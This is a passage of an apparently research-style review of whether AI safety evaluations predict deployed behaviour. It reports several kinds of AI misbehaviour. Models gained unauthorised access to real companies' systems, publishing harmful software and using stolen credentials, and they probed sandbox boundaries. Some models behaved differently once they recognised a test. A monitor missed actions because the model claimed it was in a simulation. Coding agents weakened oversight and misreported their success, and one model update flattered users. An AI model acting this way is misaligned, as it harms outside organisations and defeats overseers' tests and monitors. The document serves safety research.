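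The laboratory trial's results are therefore compatible with no benefit or a substantial one. Its tasks and participants also differed from those in the computer study, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. But a prediction of laboratory success based on the fourfold gain in the computer study would probably have been too high. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

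### Forecasts from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave with ordinary users, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the same grader counted such replies in real conversations with the new model.

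The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this high correlation may only reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which a developer already knows from the previous model. A harder test is whether the forecasts beat the assumption that rates will not change. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than two alternatives. "Challenging Prompts" is OpenAI's usual set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only some of the categories.

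| Change in the real rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Smaller | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. It did better for rates that changed a lot, but a developer can't know before release which rates those will be.

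The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether the real rate would rise or fall. Across several releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7, about what chance would give. This is good evidence for choosing realistic prompts over difficult ones when the aim is to predict ordinary use, though 13 cases is a small sample.

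The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and still got errors of this kind. The test software had differed from the real product, and they estimate that without that difference the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

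Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate an agent's tool responses. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator could also see the original run, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

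Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave under realistic conditions. These outsiders have no access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, about what would be expected from a proxy with an R² of 0.18.

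Even with private data, a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations are also useful because they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To measure it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and looked for reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

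| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But identifying a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested during the task, and neither shows that the model behaves differently as a result.

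Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, and found several related to fake or fictional content. They then suppressed these features while the model took alignment tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention being tested much less often and misbehave more. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them. How much is uncertain, because suppressing a feature can have other effects. OpenAI cites evidence from Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

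Test awareness also seems to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic's published results don't show whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

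*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on cheating, using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

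Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its score, but telling it the test's true purpose raised the score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score.

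This may explain why the results conflict. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model that thinks a test is about safety may behave more carefully, while one that thinks it is about finishing the task may ignore a warning. A developer therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for the model's awareness of being tested.

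### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update looked good in offline tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the test scores and the users' reactions.

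The trial with users was close to real use, but it measured whether they liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Training and testing thus shared a weakness, because both gave weight to users' approval. This single incident can't show how often good offline scores hide such a problem, but it does show that moving a test closer to real use doesn't help if the test still measures the wrong outcome.

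### Claude models on real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. They were also running without the safeguards used in released versions.

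The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission.

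Here the models treated real systems as part of a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test. The setup error wasn't the only possible cause, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

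Earlier assessments had been much more favourable. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misbehaviour as low. In the June system card, it rated the model's alignment risk as "very low" and its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did note there that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, so the tests had found this kind of fault but not how severe it could be. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

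Anthropic has since built two simulated tests around these conditions. One is an exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its limits. The other gives a model ordinary programming tasks that it can't finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
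| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The first test separates Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8, which the June audit had rated as similar. But across these eight models, the rank correlation between the two new tests is zero. Eight models from one company are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer who had built only one of these tests would have had little idea of the results on the other.

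It is also unclear how the first test relates to real systems. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated something about the situation as fake in its reasoning, and the situation was fake. An AI auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

### A training choice that the tests missed

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included early forms of tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

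Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a midpoint of Mythos 5's training with a broader set of alignment tasks. It then measured biased reasoning, meaning how far a model distorts evidence to justify what it is doing, on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The broader set differed from the one Anthropic had left out, so this comparison doesn't measure the exact effect of the original decision. But it suggests that a change with little effect on general test scores could still affect a more specific fault.

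Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both simulated tests, yet Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for the new generation. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, which left it less confident in what such test scores could rule out.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further actions on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found little real-world impact.

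### Why incidents can't give a rate

The incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others as severe as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. In the simulated exercise, by contrast, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 of 100 runs.

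These figures do not measure how often Mythos 5 would harm real systems in use. In most of the 481 million transcripts, a model probably had no opportunity to do so, while in the simulated exercise it had one every time. Anthropic does not know how often a model in real use has an impossible task, unclear limits and access to outside systems, which it would need to know to calculate a meaningful rate.

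The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it includes only those that someone found. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. In the worst incident, one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation also. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only what had happened, it flagged about half of the actions.

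Incident reports still help find kinds of failure that no test covers. Anthropic has added simulated versions of these incidents to its pre-release testing. Reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of comparable runs, the model's earlier test scores, and the cases in which a model stopped in the same situation. One of the models in the July incidents did stop after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most replays from that point. Without the replays, a reader might have assumed that it would usually stop.

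Random audits can estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to grade about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, whether or not anyone had complained about them. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. A rate from one group of users may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

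Zhang also warns against using these figures to compare models, because each model worked on different sessions. To learn whether a safety test predicts behaviour in use, a developer could randomly assign sessions to several versions of a model and audit a sample of each version's sessions, including some that no monitor flagged.
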